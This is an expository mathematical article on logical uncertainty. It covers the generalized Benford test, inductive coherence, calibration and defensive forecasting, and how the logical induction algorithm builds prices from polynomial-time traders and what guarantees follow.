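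The test applies to an algorithm M that assigns one probability M(N) to the Nth sentence in the language of ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, and never revises it. M passes if its probabilities for the sentences about 3 ↑^n 3 tend to log10(2) as n grows. M must also meet a time limit, explained below. In the conference version of the paper, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) add that the sequence 3 ↑^n 3 is only conjectured to follow Benford's law, and that any sufficiently fast-growing sequence that does follow it would serve as well.

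An algorithm could pass by having the number 0.301 written into its program, so the generalized test covers every list that looks like the tosses of a biased coin. This requires a definition of "looks like". Let T(N) be a time limit that increases with N. An infinite set S of sentence numbers is an irreducible pattern with probability p if it meets three conditions:

1. ZFC proves or refutes every sentence in S.
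2. Some program recognises within T(N) steps whether N belongs to S.
3. There is a constant c such that, whenever a program W of k bits picks out a subset of S within the time limit, the share of provable sentences among the first m members of the subset differs from p by less than c · k · √(log log m) / √m. This has to hold for every W and every m from 3 up to the size of the subset.

Under the third condition, no fast program can find a part of S where the sentences are true noticeably more or less often. The permitted deviation shrinks as m grows. With c = 1 and a 20-bit program, it is about 0.03 after a million sentences and about 0.0004 after ten billion. Longer programs are allowed a larger deviation because there are more of them, so some will pick out unusual subsets by luck. The formula comes from the law of the iterated logarithm, which describes how far the running average of coin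 tosses strays from its expected value. If independent coin tosses decided which sentences in S were provable, then with probability 1, S would be an irreducible pattern.

An algorithm passes the generalized test if M(N) tends to p along every irreducible pattern with probability p.

### Searching for a reference class

The algorithm that passes the test estimates the probability of sentence N from how often sentences are true in classes that contain it.

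1. List the candidate probabilities 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on up to 1.
2. List all programs of at most log N bits that accept N within T(N) steps. Each program defines a class of sentences that includes sentence N.
3. For each pair of programs X and Y, go through the sentences up to N that both accept, and search for a proof or refutation of each for T(N) steps. Stop at the first sentence that the search cannot decide. Let Q be the number of sentences decided and F the share of them that are provable.
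4. Score each candidate P on each pair by the larger of two numbers: the length of X in bits, and |F − P| · √Q divided by √(log log Q) times the length of Y in bits.
5. For each P and Y, keep the lowest score that any X achieves. Then take the highest of these over all Y. Return the P for which this figure is lowest.

X acts as the reference class and Y as a challenge to it. Suppose X has 40 bits, Y has 5 bits and F is 0.301. After 10,000 decided sentences, the second number for the candidate 0.5 is only 2.7, so 0.5 scores 40, the same as 0.301. After 100 million decided sentences, the second number for 0.5 is about 233, while 0.301 still scores 40.

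The proof that the algorithm passes uses the program Z, which recognises the irreducible pattern S, both as a reference class and as a challenge. If N is in S, choosing X = Z keeps the score of the candidate closest to p below some constant C for every Y, because no Y can pick out a part of S with an unusual frequency. The winning candidate must therefore also score below C.

Suppose a candidate differs from p by at least ε, and let Y = Z. An X of C bits or more scores at least C because of its length. There are only finitely many shorter programs, and each one that still accepts N for large N picks out a part of S whose frequency tends to p. As the number of decided sentences grows, the distance between F and the candidate raises the score above C. No such candidate can be chosen for large N, so the output tends to p.

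The time limit T(N) can be any increasing function between N and 3 ↑^k N for some fixed k. Under the test, M may run for a time proportional to T(N) · N^4 · log T(N), which is what this algorithm needs. The factor N^4 comes from the candidates, the two lists of programs and the earlier sentences, each with about N members. In an ordinary numbering, a sentence 100 bits long has a number near 2^100, so N^4 is about 10^120. The theorem also gives no useful rate of convergence. On the list 3 ↑^n 3, only the first two answers are known, and both are "no".

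A quickly recognisable set of theorems is an irreducible pattern with probability 1. Garrabrant and colleagues apply this to the list ψ, ¬¬ψ, ¬¬¬¬ψ and so on, where ψ is a theorem, and conclude that the algorithm's probabilities along the list tend to 1. They did not know whether the probabilities along the list converge when ψ is undecided. They also left open whether any algorithm could both pass the generalized test and converge to a coherent assignment.

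### Inductive coherence

The other requirement concerns logical relations between sentences instead of frequencies. A list of sentences is quickly computable if a program writes out its members in order and finishes the nth by a time polynomial in n. In *Inductive Coherence*, Garrabrant and colleagues call an algorithm inductively coherent with respect to PA if it meets three conditions, in which ⊥ is a fixed contradiction:

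1. P_n(⊥) tends to 0.
2. P_n(φ_n) converges for every quickly computable list in which PA proves that each φ_n implies φ_(n+1).
3. P_n(φ_n) + P_n(ψ_n) + P_n(χ_n) tends to 1 for any three quickly computable lists such that, for each n, PA proves that exactly one of φ_n, ψ_n and χ_n is true.

It follows that the probabilities of quickly generated theorems tend to 1. If every φ_n is a theorem, then exactly one of φ_n, ⊥ and ⊥ is true, so the third condition makes P_n(φ_n) + 2P_n(⊥) tend to 1. By the first condition P_n(⊥) tends to 0, so P_n(φ_n) tends to 1. This holds however long the proofs are. For example, suppose a program always prints 0, 1 or 2 but takes longer than any tower of exponentials to do so. The probability that P_n assigns to "on input n, it prints 0, 1 or 2" still tends to 1. The algorithm needn't run the program, and PA needn't prove that the program prints 0, 1 or 2 on every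 input.

Inductive coherence also implies coherence in the limit. A list that repeats one sentence φ forever is quickly computable, and PA proves that φ implies φ, so by the second condition P_n(φ) converges to some P∞(φ). If φ is a theorem, the previous result gives P∞(φ) = 1, which is the first clause of coherence.

For the second clause, suppose PA proves that φ and ψ exclude each other. Exactly one of φ, ψ and "neither φ nor ψ" is then true, and so is exactly one of "φ or ψ", "neither φ nor ψ" and ⊥. The third condition gives two equations:

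- P∞(φ) + P∞(ψ) + P∞(neither) = 1
- P∞(φ ∨ ψ) + P∞(neither) = 1

Subtracting one from the other gives P∞(φ ∨ ψ) = P∞(φ) + P∞(ψ).

The second condition also helps to show that P_n(φ_n) tends to 0 when φ_1, φ_2, … is an infinite list of mutually exclusive sentences. Let ψ_n be "one of φ_1 to φ_n is true". Each ψ_n implies the next, so P_n(ψ_n) converges to some q, and P_n(¬ψ_n) converges to 1 − q. Exactly one of ψ_(n−1), φ_n and ¬ψ_n is true, so P_n(φ_n) must tend to 0 if P_n(ψ_(n−1)) also tends to q. The printed proof does not justify this limit for P_n(ψ_(n−1)), but it follows from applying the second condition to a list that contains ψ_n at even stages and ψ_(n−1) at odd stages. The estimates along this mixed list converge, so the two limits are equal.

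The restriction to polynomial time loses little generality. An earlier definition, in the 2015 forum post *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, covers every computable list and uses the latest sentence that the program has finished by stage n. The list of these latest sentences can be computed in polynomial time by running the program for n steps, so inductive coherence also covers slow lists, with a delay. The program-drawing version of Demski's prior satisfies all three conditions.

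Neither requirement replaces the other:

| List of sentences | Generalized Benford test | Inductive coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Quickly recognisable theorems | tends to 1 | tends to 1 |
| "This remote digit of π is a 7", if irreducible | tends to 1/10 | no particular value |
| Three lists with exactly one true sentence at each n, but no stable frequencies | no condition on the sum | sum tends to 1 |
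| Con, ¬¬Con, ¬¬¬¬Con, ... | may never settle | converges |

Inductive coherence requires the probabilities of the ten possible values of a remote digit of π to add up to 1 in the limit. Giving 0.91 to one value and 0.01 to each of the others satisfies that condition, and so does giving 0.1 to each. In 2016 Garrabrant and colleagues did not yet know how to combine the two requirements, but the logical induction criterion, published later that year, implies both inductive coherence and a version of the requirement in the second row.

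### Sentences that defeat every computable forecast

No computable sequence of estimates is calibrated on every quickly computable list. The method of self-reference behind Gödel's theorem gives, for each n, a sentence φ_n such that PA proves

φ_n is true if and only if P_n(φ_n) < 1/2.

Each sentence is true if its forecast is below 1/2 and false otherwise. The frequency of truth is therefore 1 among the forecasts below 1/2 and 0 among the others. At least one of these two groups is infinite, and its average error is at least 1/2.

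The program D, which earlier ruled out computable coherent assignments, used the same device against an algorithm's final answer, but here the algorithm may revise its estimates. After stage n, it can look up P_n(φ_n) and give φ_n the correct probability of 0 or 1, so the sentences φ_n don't prevent the estimates from converging to a coherent limit.

They also do not make the overall average wrong. If the forecasts alternate between 0.49 and 0.51, half the sentences are true and the average forecast is 0.5. The failure appears only when one checks the 0.49 forecasts and the 0.51 forecasts separately, since each group is off by 0.51. *Defensive Forecasting* (Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, 2005) describes a rule that gets the overall average right on any list. It forecasts 1 if more sentences have been true so far than the forecasts add up to, and 0 if fewer have been. The two totals never differ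 by more than 1, but the forecasts carry no useful information about the next sentence.

Hilary Putnam used a similar construction in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic. Given a computable method for predicting the colours of objects, he described a computable sequence in which the next object is not red whenever a run of red objects has led the method to predict another red one. Every computable method therefore fails to learn some computable regularity.

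In 1985 David Oakes and Dawid proved the corresponding result for calibration. *Failure of Calibration is Typical* (Belot 2013) presents it as a game against nature, in which it snows on a given day exactly when the forecast probability of snow is below 0.5. In arithmetic, the sentence itself describes the algorithm and its truth value depends on the algorithm's output, so there is no opponent choosing the outcomes.

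How common such failures are depends on how one measures sets of sequences. Dawid proved that every forecaster who starts with a prior and conditions on the data gives probability 1 to its own calibration. Belot proved that each forecaster fails on sequences that are typical in the topological sense. In his proof, two players take turns extending a sequence, and one of them always plays against the forecast until the average error in one group reaches 0.25. That player can do this infinitely often whatever the other does. Belot takes this as a reason to doubt that rationality requires confidence in one's own calibration.

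Belot's theorem implies little about lists of mathematical sentences, however. When a program writes out the list and PA decides each sentence, the truth values form a computable sequence. There are only countably many such sequences, so they form a negligible set in Belot's topology, and a forecaster could in principle be calibrated on nearly all the sequences that matter here.

Sentences of the form "A(N) is below 1/2" do not make the Benford algorithm A fail the test, because the programs that look for patterns are limited to T(N) steps (an argument given here). Computing A(N) can take far longer, so those programs may be unable to tell which forecasts are high and which are low. If the sentences form an irreducible pattern with probability p, then A(N) tends to p. If p were below 1/2, all but finitely many of the sentences would be true, and if p were above 1/2, all but finitely many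 would be false. Either case contradicts the value of p, so p must be 1/2. If the sentences form no irreducible pattern, the test places no requirement on A's forecasts for them.

### Random forecasts

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in 1998 that a forecaster who chooses forecasts at random can be calibrated on every sequence, with probability 1. An opponent who picks the outcomes may know the probability of each forecast but must fix the outcome before seeing which forecast is drawn. Belot points out that randomness makes no difference if the opponent can see the draw first.

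Suppose the forecaster tosses a coin each time to choose between 0.49 and 0.51, and the opponent alternates between true and false. About half the outcomes are then true for each forecast value, so the average errors are only 0.01 and −0.01. If the opponent chose "true" more often, the forecaster would raise both forecast values.

Full calibration needs ever more precise forecasts, because some error remains as long as the possible forecasts stay a fixed distance apart. V'yugin proves that if the distance is at least Δ, an opponent can repeatedly force an error of Δ/4 or more on one side of 1/2. The error is the sum of t_n − p_n over the forecasts on that side, divided by the total number of forecasts. In the example, Δ is 0.02 and each side gets half the forecasts, so the error is 0.005, exactly Δ/4.

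This method suits mathematical sentences because a sentence of arithmetic can describe the chance of each forecast being made but cannot refer to the result of a physical coin toss. The forecaster needs real random bits, however, because if it takes them from a program with a known starting value, its forecasts are computable again and the self-referring sentences make them fail as before.

### Tests that vary continuously

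One can also keep the forecasts deterministic and restrict the tests. Vovk and colleagues represent a test as a gambler who gets rich by betting against the forecasts if the forecasts are systematically wrong. Before each forecast, the gambler announces a stake S(p) for every possible forecast p. Once the forecast p is made and the truth value t is known, the gambler gains S(p) · (t − p). A positive stake is a bet that the sentence is true, and a negative stake is a bet that it is false.

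If S is continuous, the forecaster can always prevent a gain:

- If S(p) = 0 for some p, forecast that p. The gambler then bets nothing.
- If S is positive everywhere, forecast 1. The gambler pays full price for a bet that can return at most that price.
- If S is negative everywhere, forecast 0, for the same reason in reverse.

A continuous function that is positive at one point and negative at another must be 0 somewhere in between, so one of the three cases always applies. Leonid Levin stated a more general version of this result in 1976.

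The gambler who exploits the self-referring sentences bets on "true" when the forecast is below 1/2 and on "false" otherwise, so the stake jumps from positive to negative at 1/2 without passing through 0. A continuous stake has to be almost the same for forecasts of 0.4999 and 0.5001.

Suppose the forecaster faces a mixture of continuous tests that cover every neighbourhood of every probability. If it always answered exactly 1/2, every φ_n would be false, and tests that bet on "false" near 1/2 would start to win. The point where the combined stake is 0 would then move slightly below 1/2, which would make the next sentences true. The forecasts approach 1/2, and about half the sentences are true. Every forecast is still on the wrong side of 1/2, but nobody can detect this by reading the forecasts to a fixed finite precision.

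Forecasts can pass such tests and still be uninformative, for the same reason that calibrated forecasts can. Vovk and colleagues therefore let the stakes also depend on information available before each forecast. For mathematical sentences, the stakes could depend on the sentence itself.

The two methods are closely related. In *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting*, Vovk (2007) obtains random forecasts by averaging a discontinuous stake over nearby probabilities to make it continuous. For the gambler who stakes 1 on "true" when the probability is below 1/2 and 1 on "false" otherwise, the stakes at 0.49 and 0.51 average to 0 with equal weights, so the forecaster picks one of these two numbers at random with equal chances.

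Whether the sentence is true or false, the gambler either gains 0.51 or loses 0.49, and the expected gain is 0.01. Halving the distance between the two possible forecasts at every round keeps the total expected gain below 0.02, however long the game lasts. Vovk proves that for questions with two answers, two possible forecasts per round are always enough, and they can be as close together as one likes.

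Logical induction uses the deterministic method, with betting strategies that must vary continuously with the probabilities.

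## How does logical induction construct its probabilities?

Logical induction treats the estimates P_n(φ) as prices in a betting market and requires that no quick betting program with bounded risk can make unlimited gains at those prices. Continuous defensive forecasting, described in the previous section, handles one question at a time and is given each answer before the next question. But logical induction has to set prices for all sentences together, and bets can stay open for a very long time, or forever if PA doesn't decide the sentence.

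### Shares, prices and theorems

A share in φ pays one dollar if φ is true and nothing if it is false. P_n(φ) is the price of a share on day n. Anyone may buy or sell any number of shares at that price, including fractions. Someone who buys a share at 0.30 gains 0.70 if φ is true and loses 0.30 if it is false, while the seller loses 0.70 if φ is true and gains 0.30 if it is false.

A logical inductor gets its information about which sentences are true from a program that Garrabrant and colleagues call a deductive process. On each day n, the program releases a finite set of sentences D_n, which includes every sentence it released before. In their standard example, D_n contains the theorems of PA that have a proof of at most n characters.

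Shares in undecided sentences never pay out, so the value of a trader's holdings must depend on what could still be true. A world assigns "true" or "false" to every sentence. It is plausible on day n if it makes every sentence in D_n true and obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not". These rules treat equations and sentences that begin with a quantifier as unanalysed units. A plausible world may therefore make both "1 + 1 = 2" and "1 + 1 = 3" true until D_n contains theorems that exclude this. The algorithm's only source of information about numbers is a stream of messages such as "sentence 92,305 or sentence 19,666 is true".

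A trader is a program that outputs an order for each day. The order covers finitely many sentences and gives, for each one, a formula that computes how many shares to buy or sell from the prices up to and including that day. The formula may combine prices and rational numbers by adding, multiplying, taking the larger of two numbers, and dividing by a number that is at least 1. These operations are all continuous, so a small change in the prices cannot make the number of shares jump.

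One such order buys the cheaper of φ and ¬¬φ and sells the same number of shares of the other, with that number equal to the price difference. If the prices are 0.50 and 0.60, it buys 0.1 shares at 0.50 and sells 0.1 shares at 0.60, which earns one cent whether φ is true or false.

### What counts as exploitation

Let s_i(φ) be the number of shares of φ that a trader buys on day i, with sales counted as negative. Let W(φ) be 1 if φ is true in the world W and 0 if it is false. After n days, the trader's holdings have the following net value in W:

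the sum, over all days i ≤ n and all sentences φ, of s_i(φ) · (W(φ) − P_i(φ)).

Garrabrant and colleagues say that a trader exploits the market if the values of its holdings, taken over every day n and every world that is plausible on day n, are bounded below but not above. A market is a logical inductor if it cannot be exploited by any trader that computes its order for day n in time polynomial in n.

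Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is always $0.50 and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem appears on day 20, the trader could have lost at most $9.50 in any plausible world before then. From that day on, every share is worth $1 in all plausible worlds, so the trader exploits the market by gaining $0.50 a day forever.

A trader can also exploit a market by buying only undecided sentences. PA proves "Con or ¬Con2", although it proves neither Con nor ¬Con2. Suppose a trader spends five dollars on ten shares of Con at 0.20 and ten of ¬Con2 at 0.30. At first, both sentences are false together in some plausible worlds, so the trader could lose the five dollars. Once the deductive process releases "Con or ¬Con2", the shares are worth at least ten dollars in every plausible world, a gain of at least five. A trader that could repeat this purchase every day would exploit the market.

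### A weaker and a stricter Dutch book

The bookmaker in the classical Dutch book argument may know any logical fact and compute for any length of time. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes its criterion as a weakening of the classical ban on Dutch books.

The criterion allows a trader to have information that the prices do not yet reflect. For example, a trader whose program contains the 10^100th digit of π could buy a share in the correct claim for ten cents and gain ninety. This is a classical Dutch book, but it isn't exploitation, because the gain is limited. Its gains could be unlimited only if the price stayed well below a dollar, so the trader could keep buying at a profit.

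The criterion is also stricter than the classical condition in one respect. A classical bookmaker has to profit in every consistent case, whereas a trader only needs its losses to stay bounded while its gains grow without limit in some plausible worlds. A coherent assignment may give Con probability 0 without exposing the reasoner to a certain loss. But a trader could then take one free share of Con every day, and after n days its shares would be worth n dollars in the worlds where Con is true. The trader would still exploit the market if the price started at 1/2 and halved every day, because all its shares together would cost less than a dollar.

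### Finding prices for one trader

The algorithm starts with a single trader. Given the trader's order for day n, it looks for prices at which the order can gain almost nothing in any world.

With one sentence, the previous section's argument about continuous stakes shows that such a price exists. With several sentences, the number of shares of φ may depend on the price of ψ and vice versa, so the prices cannot be set one at a time. Garrabrant and colleagues instead use Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. If k sentences appear in the order, a list of their prices is a point in a k-dimensional cube with sides from 0 to 1. They define a map that adds to each price the number of shares the order would buy at the current prices, then replaces results below 0 with 0 and results above 1 with 1. This map is continuous, and by Brouwer's theorem, every continuous map from such a cube to itself leaves at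 least one point unchanged.

At that point, the order can buy φ only if the price of φ is already 1, since otherwise the map would raise the price. Similarly, it can sell φ only if the price is 0. Buying at 1 and selling at 0 never make money, so the order gains nothing in any world.

The fixed-point prices may be irrational. For example, an order for 1 − 2p² shares at price p is zero only at 1/√2, or about 0.7071. On day n, the algorithm therefore accepts any rational prices at which the order gains at most 2^−n in every world. At 0.7, the order in the example buys 0.02 shares and can gain at most 0.006, which is within the day 7 limit of about 0.0078. Because orders are continuous, all prices close enough to the fixed point pass this test, so the algorithm can try all lists of rational prices one by one and is sure to find a suitable one. If the order mentions k sentences, each test involves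 at most 2^k combinations of truth values.

If the algorithm sets prices this way every day, the trader's total gain stays below one dollar (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ...) in every world.

### One day by hand

Let φ be Goldbach's conjecture, and suppose that on day 5 a trader orders 10 · (0.5 − p) shares of φ at price p, but never buys or sells more than one share. The trader buys at prices below 0.5 and sells at prices above it, and the amount changes gradually as the price moves between 0.4 and 0.6.

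| Price | Order | Gain if φ is true | Gain if φ is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | buy 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.45 | buy 0.5 | 0.275 | −0.225 |
| 0.5 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 0.52 | sell 0.2 | −0.096 | 0.104 |
| 1 | sell 1 | 0 | 1 |

The limit for day 5 is 1/32, or about 0.031. If the search tries 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, it rejects the first two and returns P_5(φ) = 0.5. Any value from about 0.494 to 0.506 would pass.

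Applying Brouwer's map repeatedly would not find this price. Starting from 0.45, the map adds half a share and gives 0.95. At 0.95 the trader sells one share, so the next value is 0, and the values then alternate between 1 and 0 forever. Brouwer's theorem guarantees only that a suitable point exists, so the algorithm has to search for it.

The price of 0.5 in this example depends only on the trader's rule, not on evidence about Goldbach's conjecture. Evidence can affect the price only through competition between many traders.

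### Why an order may not jump

Suppose the trader instead buys one share whenever the price is below 0.5 and sells one share otherwise. At any price p below 0.5, it gains 1 − p if φ is true, which is more than 0.5. At any price p of 0.5 or more, it gains p if φ is false, which is at least 0.5. The possible gain is therefore at least half a dollar at every price, so from day 2 on the search would never end. With a very steep slope, the search could still end. For example, with a factor of a million in place of 10, prices within about 0.00000006 of 0.5 would pass on day 5.

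The trader with the jump may still guess wrong about Goldbach's conjecture and lose. But let χ_n be a sentence that PA proves equivalent to "the price of χ_n on day n is below 0.5", as in the previous section's argument against computable forecasts. The trader always bets correctly on χ_n and gains at least half a dollar. By waiting until the deductive process has decided one such sentence before betting on the next, it keeps its risk below a dollar and exploits any computable market, so no algorithm could meet the criterion if it allowed jumps.

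Continuity would not be enough to prevent exploitation if traders had unlimited computing time. Since the market is computable, a slow trader could calculate the price of χ_n in advance, then place an order to buy or sell one share regardless of the price. Such an order is continuous, yet this trader would make the same gains as the one with the jump. Therefore (a step derived here), no algorithm can compute the prices P_n(χ_n) of a logical inductor in time polynomial in n. If one could, the slow trader would run in polynomial time and exploit the market.

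Another way to allow a threshold is to let the trader accept a range of amounts at exactly that price. *Market Logic I*, a forum post about markets of this kind, uses a theorem of Shizuo Kakutani that applies to such orders. The trader buys one share below 0.5, sells one above it, and accepts any amount in between at 0.5. The market can then choose the price 0.5 and the amount zero. But a search for approximate prices no longer works, because the trader still buys a full share at 0.4999. The post does not construct a computable version. *Bounded Oracle Induction* points out that Brouwer's theorem is a special case of Kakutani's, and rebuilds the algorithm with a reflective oracle, an imagined device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it.

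### Limiting each trader's losses

The algorithm will combine many traders into one, and a trader with unlimited losses could cancel out another's unlimited gains. The algorithm therefore gives each trader a budget of b dollars. If a day's order could lose more in some plausible world than remains of the budget in that world, the algorithm scales the whole order down until the loss fits the remaining budget in every plausible world. The trader then places no orders from the next day on. A trader whose losses would always have stayed below b dollars is unaffected.

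For example, suppose a trader with a budget of one dollar buys one share of φ a day at 0.40. After two days it could lose as much as 0.80, which leaves 0.20 for the third day, so the algorithm halves that day's order. After that, the trader can't buy any more. But if the deductive process outputs φ on the third day, φ is true in every plausible world, so the trader's holdings can no longer lose money and it can keep buying every day.

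The released theorems affect prices only through these budgets. The search for prices doesn't use D_n and limits the gain in every world, even those that contradict a theorem. Once φ is released, buyers can keep buying it without limit, while sellers lose money on each share they sell for less than a dollar and eventually use up their budgets.

The scaling also keeps orders continuous in the price. If orders that exceed the budget were cancelled instead, there could be no stable price, because whether a trader can afford an order depends on the price. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, restate the algorithm with this cancellation rule and remark that it makes no difference. But suppose one trader has 0.45 dollars left and always orders one share of φ, and another always sells half a share. Under the cancellation rule, the two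 together buy half a share at prices up to 0.45 and sell half a share at higher prices, so no price is stable. With scaling, the first trader buys 0.45/p shares at prices p above 0.45. At 0.90 this is half a share, and the two orders cancel out. The market that Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose themselves avoids the problem, because a trader there has to be able to afford its order at every price.

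### Combining all the traders

No program can decide in general whether another program runs in polynomial time, so the algorithm lists all pairs of a program and a polynomial. To find a trader's order for day n, it runs the program for at most the number of steps the polynomial gives for n. If the program has not produced a valid order by then, the trader places none. The resulting list contains every polynomial-time trader and no others.

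Trader k in the list joins on day k. The algorithm runs copies of it with budgets of 1, 2, 3 and so on, and multiplies the orders of the copy with budget b by 2^−(k+b). There are infinitely many copies, but the algorithm can compute their combined order as a finite sum. On day n, only the first n traders take part, and the algorithm can calculate a bound on what they could have lost so far. All copies of a trader with a budget above that bound place the same orders, so the algorithm can add their weights.

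Suppose trader 1 is the one with the sloping rule, trader 2 always orders one share of φ, and the others place no orders. Trader 1's copies have a total weight of 1/2 and trader 2's have 1/4. If neither has traded before, the combined order at a price p between 0.4 and 0.6 is 5 · (0.5 − p) + 0.25 shares, which is zero at p = 0.55. At that price, trader 1 sells half a share and trader 2 buys a whole one, and weighting reduces each order to a quarter of a share. If the deductive process then releases φ, trader 1 keeps losing money, its copies run out of money one after another, and the price rises to 1.

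The copies together can lose at most two dollars in a plausible world, because the sum of b · 2^−(k+b) over all k and b is 2. If some trader exploits the market, its losses stay below some budget b, so the algorithm never restricts the copy with that budget. That copy's gains grow without limit even when multiplied by its small weight, and the other copies lose at most two dollars, so the combined trader exploits the market too.

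### Publishing the prices

Each day, the algorithm uses the previous prices and D_n to compute the combined trader's order, then publishes prices at which this order can gain at most 2^−n. The combined trader therefore gains less than a dollar in total and does not exploit the market. It would exploit the market if any polynomial-time trader did, so no polynomial-time trader does, and the prices form a logical inductor. In a comment on Yuan's article, Oscar Cunningham points out that the combined trader is not itself efficiently computable. The construction still works because the algorithm only needs to be able to compute the combined trader's orders.

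The same inequalities limit how much each trader can gain (this calculation is added here). The combined trader gains less than one dollar, and the other copies together lose at most two. So the copy of trader k with budget b can never gain more than 3 · 2^(k+b) dollars. For trader 10 with a budget of 5, the limit is 98,304 dollars. For trader 1,000 it has more than 300 digits, so a pattern that only traders far down the list detect may go uncorrected for a very long time.

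The algorithm computes each day's prices in finitely many steps. On day n, it runs n traders for a limited number of steps, checks finitely many combinations of truth values against the finite set D_n, and searches for prices that are guaranteed to exist. It never has to determine whether a sentence is provable, only whether the deductive process has released it. Sentences that do not appear in the combined order get price 0, so on any given day all but finitely many theorems have probability 0.

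The limit P∞ is coherent, as the next section explains, so by the earlier results no algorithm computes it. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that no computable function gives a deadline even for theorems alone. Since logical inductors are non-dogmatic, such a deadline would let the double search described earlier decide whether a given sentence is a theorem, by finding either a proof or a price that is still too low after the deadline.

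### A criterion that an algorithm can meet

Logical induction resembles a top-down definition in one way, because its criterion does not mention the algorithm. Every theorem that follows from the criterion therefore holds for any market that meets it.

But the criterion doesn't specify an ideal assignment. Changing the prices on any finite number of days doesn't affect whether a market meets it, and the criterion doesn't fix the limiting probability of Con. The value the algorithm reaches may depend on the order in which it lists traders and candidate prices. Two of the criterion's restrictions are there to make the construction work. Traders must be continuous so that stable prices exist, and they must be fast enough for the algorithm to list but too slow to calculate the day's prices in advance. If either restriction were dropped, no computable market could meet the criterion, as the sentences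 χ_n show. The choice of polynomial time matters less. Garrabrant and colleagues say linear time would work equally well, though the market would learn fewer patterns.

The method is mainly constructive, since the criterion specifies what one can guarantee about a computable sequence of prices. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* acknowledges that the way the algorithm updates its probabilities is "not very transparent". With Demski's prior, one can explain a sentence's probability by how often a random process keeps the sentence. In a logical inductor, the price comes from a balance among many programs, most of which have no interpretation.

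The criterion also assumes classical logic, and *Market Logic I* argues that logical induction therefore provides no independent reason to accept classical probability. Every plausible world makes exactly one of φ and ¬φ true, so a trader can profit whenever the prices of the two don't add up to 1, even before the deductive process releases any theorem. According to the post, an earlier draft achieved the same effect with exchange rules that let traders swap a fifth of a share in φ and a fifth of a share in ¬φ for a fifth of a dollar. Sam Eisenstat has worked out a version based on intuitionistic logic, which does not assume that every sentence is either true or false. In that version, the two prices need not add up to 1.

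PA proves that each instance of ψ(x) implies "there is an x with ψ(x)", so a coherent limit gives the existential sentence at least as high a probability as each of its instances. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh therefore go too far when they object that the method ignores the structure of quantified sentences and so implies nothing about how these probabilities are related. The method does lack the Gaifman condition, which no limit-computable assignment that is coherent over PA can satisfy.

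They also object that the method takes a theory such as PA as given and offers no reason to trust it. The algorithm treats whatever the deductive process releases as settled. If the process released the theorems of an inconsistent theory, it would eventually rule out every world. The set of plausible values would then stop growing, and no trader could exploit the market, whatever its prices were.

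## Which calibration and learning guarantees does logical induction give, and which can it not give?

Garrabrant and colleagues prove most of their guarantees by the same method. They suppose that a guarantee fails and describe a polynomial-time trader that would then exploit the market. A logical inductor allows no such trader, so the guarantee holds. The trader's program may contain facts that nobody knows, such as the day from which a price stays within a cent of its limit, because the criterion excludes every quick trader, whether or not anyone could write it. (The sketches below use sharp thresholds. The actual traders phase their orders in gradually, since orders must vary continuously with the prices.)

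### Convergence and coherence in the limit

The prices P_n(φ) converge for every sentence φ, decided or not. If the price of φ instead kept falling below 0.40 and rising above 0.60, a trader could buy a share at each low and sell it at the next high, gaining at least twenty cents each time, whether φ is true or false.

The trader must never hold more than one share. If it bought a share every day the price was low, it might buy 10 before the first rise, 100 before the second and 1,000 before the third. It would profit from each batch, but the amount at risk would grow without limit, and exploitation requires bounded losses.

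The limit P∞ is also coherent. If the price of a theorem settled below 1, a trader could exploit the market by buying a share every day, as in the earlier example of "1 + 1 = 2". For the second clause of coherence, suppose φ and ψ provably exclude each other and their prices settle at 0.30 and 0.20, while the price of φ ∨ ψ settles at 0.45. Every day, a trader can sell one share each of φ and ψ for a total of 0.50 and buy one share of φ ∨ ψ for 0.45. Once the released theorems rule out the worlds in which both φ and ψ are true, the three holdings cancel in every plausible world, and the trader keeps five cents a day.

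### Theorems before their proofs

Let φ_1, φ_2, φ_3, ... be a list of theorems that a program writes out in polynomial time. Then P_n(φ_n) tends to 1, however long the proofs are. If the price of φ_n on day n fell below 0.90 infinitely often, a trader could buy one share at such a price, wait for the deductive process to settle it, and then buy the next. It would never risk more than 0.90 at a time and would gain at least 0.10 per share. The waits may be enormous, but over infinitely many days the trader's total profit would grow without bound.

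The trader must also stay within its time limit when checking whether a proof has arrived, so on day n it runs the slow check for at most n steps. This may delay detection, but the trader eventually detects every proof.

The nth sentence need not be paired with the nth day. The list φ_1, φ_4, φ_9, ... is also quick to write out, so the price of φ_(n²) on day n tends to 1 as well. The prices also stay high, in the sense that the largest gap between P_m(φ_n) and 1 over all days m from n onward tends to 0 as n grows.

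A related theorem applies even to sentences that PA never decides. If the price of every φ_n reaches 0.70 on some day after day n, then for large n it is already at least about 0.70 on day n. Otherwise a trader could profit by buying early and selling when the price rises.

The prices also become consistent with relations between sentences. Suppose a program quickly writes out seven sentences for each n, and PA proves that exactly three of the seven are true. For large n, the seven prices on day n add up to nearly 3, because if they added up to 3.20, a trader could sell one share of each and later pay out only 3 dollars. The theorem doesn't imply that the three true sentences have the highest prices.

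### Frequencies on lists that look random

Many lists mix true and false sentences in an order that no quick program seems able to predict. An example is "the A(n)th digit of π is a 7", where A(n) grows too fast for anyone to compute the digit by day n.

Garrabrant and colleagues define what the price should be using a weighting, which gives the nth sentence on the list a weight w_n from 0 to 1. The weights must add up to infinity. If every weight is 0 or 1, the weighting picks out infinitely many sentences from the list. A quick program must be able to write, for each n, a formula that computes w_n from the prices up to day n, using the same continuous operations as a trader's order.

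A list of decided sentences is pseudorandom with frequency p if the weighted share of true sentences tends to p for every such weighting. If a quickly computable list is pseudorandom with frequency p, then P_n(φ_n) tends to p.

Suppose p is 0.10 but the price falls below 0.08 infinitely often. A trader buys on those days, holding at most one share at a time whose sentence is still undecided. PA eventually decides each sentence, so the trader can keep buying forever. Its purchases form a weighting, so a tenth of its shares pay out in the long run. The trader pays less than eight cents for shares that return ten cents on average, so its gains grow without limit.

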